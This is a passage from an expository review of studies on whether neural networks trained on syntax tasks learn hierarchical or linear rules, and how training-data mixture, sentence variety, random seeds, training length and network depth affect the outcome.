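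A better comparison uses training sets that contain both kinds of sentence. When 1% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded and the rest right-branching, the runs consistently learned the linear rule. When centre-embedded sentences dominated, most runs that settled on a rule learned the hierarchical one. Both groups of networks had seen clauses attached to subjects, so unfamiliarity with such clauses can't explain the difference.

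The tense task supports the same conclusion. Its training examples can include both right-branching and centre-embedded sentences without revealing the rule, and Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most seeds did worse than guessing on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule for both kinds of sentence.

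### Runs that do not settle on a rule

Many of Qin and colleagues' runs kept changing their answers to the withheld questions long after their ordinary test scores had levelled off. To measure this, the researchers tested each run every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change between neighbouring tests:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

Here $\text{Acc}_t$ is the score at test $t$, and $T$ is the set of tests. Runs with a low value ended near 0% or 100% when the training data contained a variety of sentence structures, while runs with a high value often ended in between. Instability was most common when the data mixed the two kinds of sentence. In one such mix, with 10% right-branching sentences, some stable runs learned the hierarchical rule and others learned the linear one.

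The two clusters were clear only after Qin and colleagues set aside the unstable runs, so the clusters don't show how often the data produces the hierarchical rule. An unstable run's final score also depends on when training stops, so two researchers could train identical networks for slightly different lengths of time and report different rules. With only three final scores per condition, a researcher couldn't tell whether the scores differed because of the seeds or because a run was still fluctuating when training stopped.

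The variety of the copied sentences also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct grammatical structures among the centre-embedded sentences and again trained 50 seeds per training set. Runs with fewer than five structures were stable but learned no general rule. Those with only one applied the hierarchical rule to structures like the one they had seen and did no better than guessing on very different ones. Many runs were unstable with between five and 20 structures, while training with at least 50 reliably led to the hierarchical rule. A researcher who compared two training sets without matching their variety could mistake the effect of variety for an effect of centre embedding.

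### More seeds, longer training and different depths

Zhao and colleagues repeated the data contrast with 80 seeds per condition and 600,000 training steps instead of 300,000. The average score was near 0% when few of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, but jumped to about 80% when 10% of them were. At that share, the runs formed one cluster at 0% and another between 80% and 100%, so an average of 80% means at least four-fifths of the runs were in the upper cluster.

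That jump is far larger than the variation seeds would cause in an average over 80 runs. A researcher would usually have seen it with three runs at the 10% share, because at least two would land in the upper cluster about 90% of the time or more. But all three would land there at least 51% of the time, and a researcher who saw that result could wrongly conclude that the data always produces the hierarchical rule.

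Zhao and colleagues also compared networks with three and six layers, using data in which 90% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded. The three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some learned the linear rule and scored 0%. Although the distributions differ, a comparison of averages over three runs could easily wrongly favour the three-layer networks. If one of three six-layer runs scored 0% and the others 100%, their average would be 67%, slightly below the three-layer networks' 70%. That would happen about a quarter of the time even if only one six-layer run in ten learned the linear rule.

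The claim that deeper networks are more hierarchical is ambiguous because six-layer networks were more likely to apply the hierarchical rule everywhere, but also more likely to apply the linear rule everywhere.

### Which explanations survive

The evidence that architecture affects the choice of rule is strong. Among recurrent networks trained in the same way, those that followed the correct tree learned the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Location-based attention made GRUs favour the main auxiliary in two separate sets of 100 runs. There is equally strong evidence that the mixture of copied sentences changes how often transformers learn each rule. For questions, there is also evidence that stacks have an effect, but it comes from only five runs per type.

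Broader versions of these claims have less support. McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2020 that generalizing as people do may require an architecture with built-in grammatical structure. But with suitable data, most of Qin and colleagues' transformers learned the hierarchical rule on both tasks without such structure. Centre-embedded sentences are not enough by themselves to make networks learn that rule. They made up about two-fifths of the sentences that McCoy and colleagues' networks copied in the 2018 language with agreement, but most of the LSTMs still followed the linear rule.

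An inability to find the main auxiliary does not fully explain why those LSTMs differed. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal states, and the classifiers could identify the main auxiliary in LSTMs and in GRUs without attention. Their internal states contained the information that the hierarchical rule requires, but the networks used the other rule.

The studies also trained their networks for different lengths of time and to predict different things. According to Qin and colleagues, earlier researchers concluded that transformers follow linear rules, until Murty and colleagues (2023) found that some switch to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after ordinary performance has levelled off. Ahuja and colleagues (2024) then found the hierarchical rule only in transformers trained to predict every word of the text. The recurrent networks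 learned only to produce the output sentence, so they differ from Qin and colleagues' transformers in objective and length of training as well as architecture.

Qin and colleagues found that centre-embedded sentences, the most effective training data, reliably led networks to learn the hierarchical rule when the sentences were varied enough. Zhao and colleagues still found a cluster of runs that learned the linear rule when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, and suggest that their data may not have been varied enough. The two studies also trained networks for different lengths of time, which could matter. Training networks on both datasets for both lengths, with the same number of seeds in each of the four conditions, would separate these explanations.
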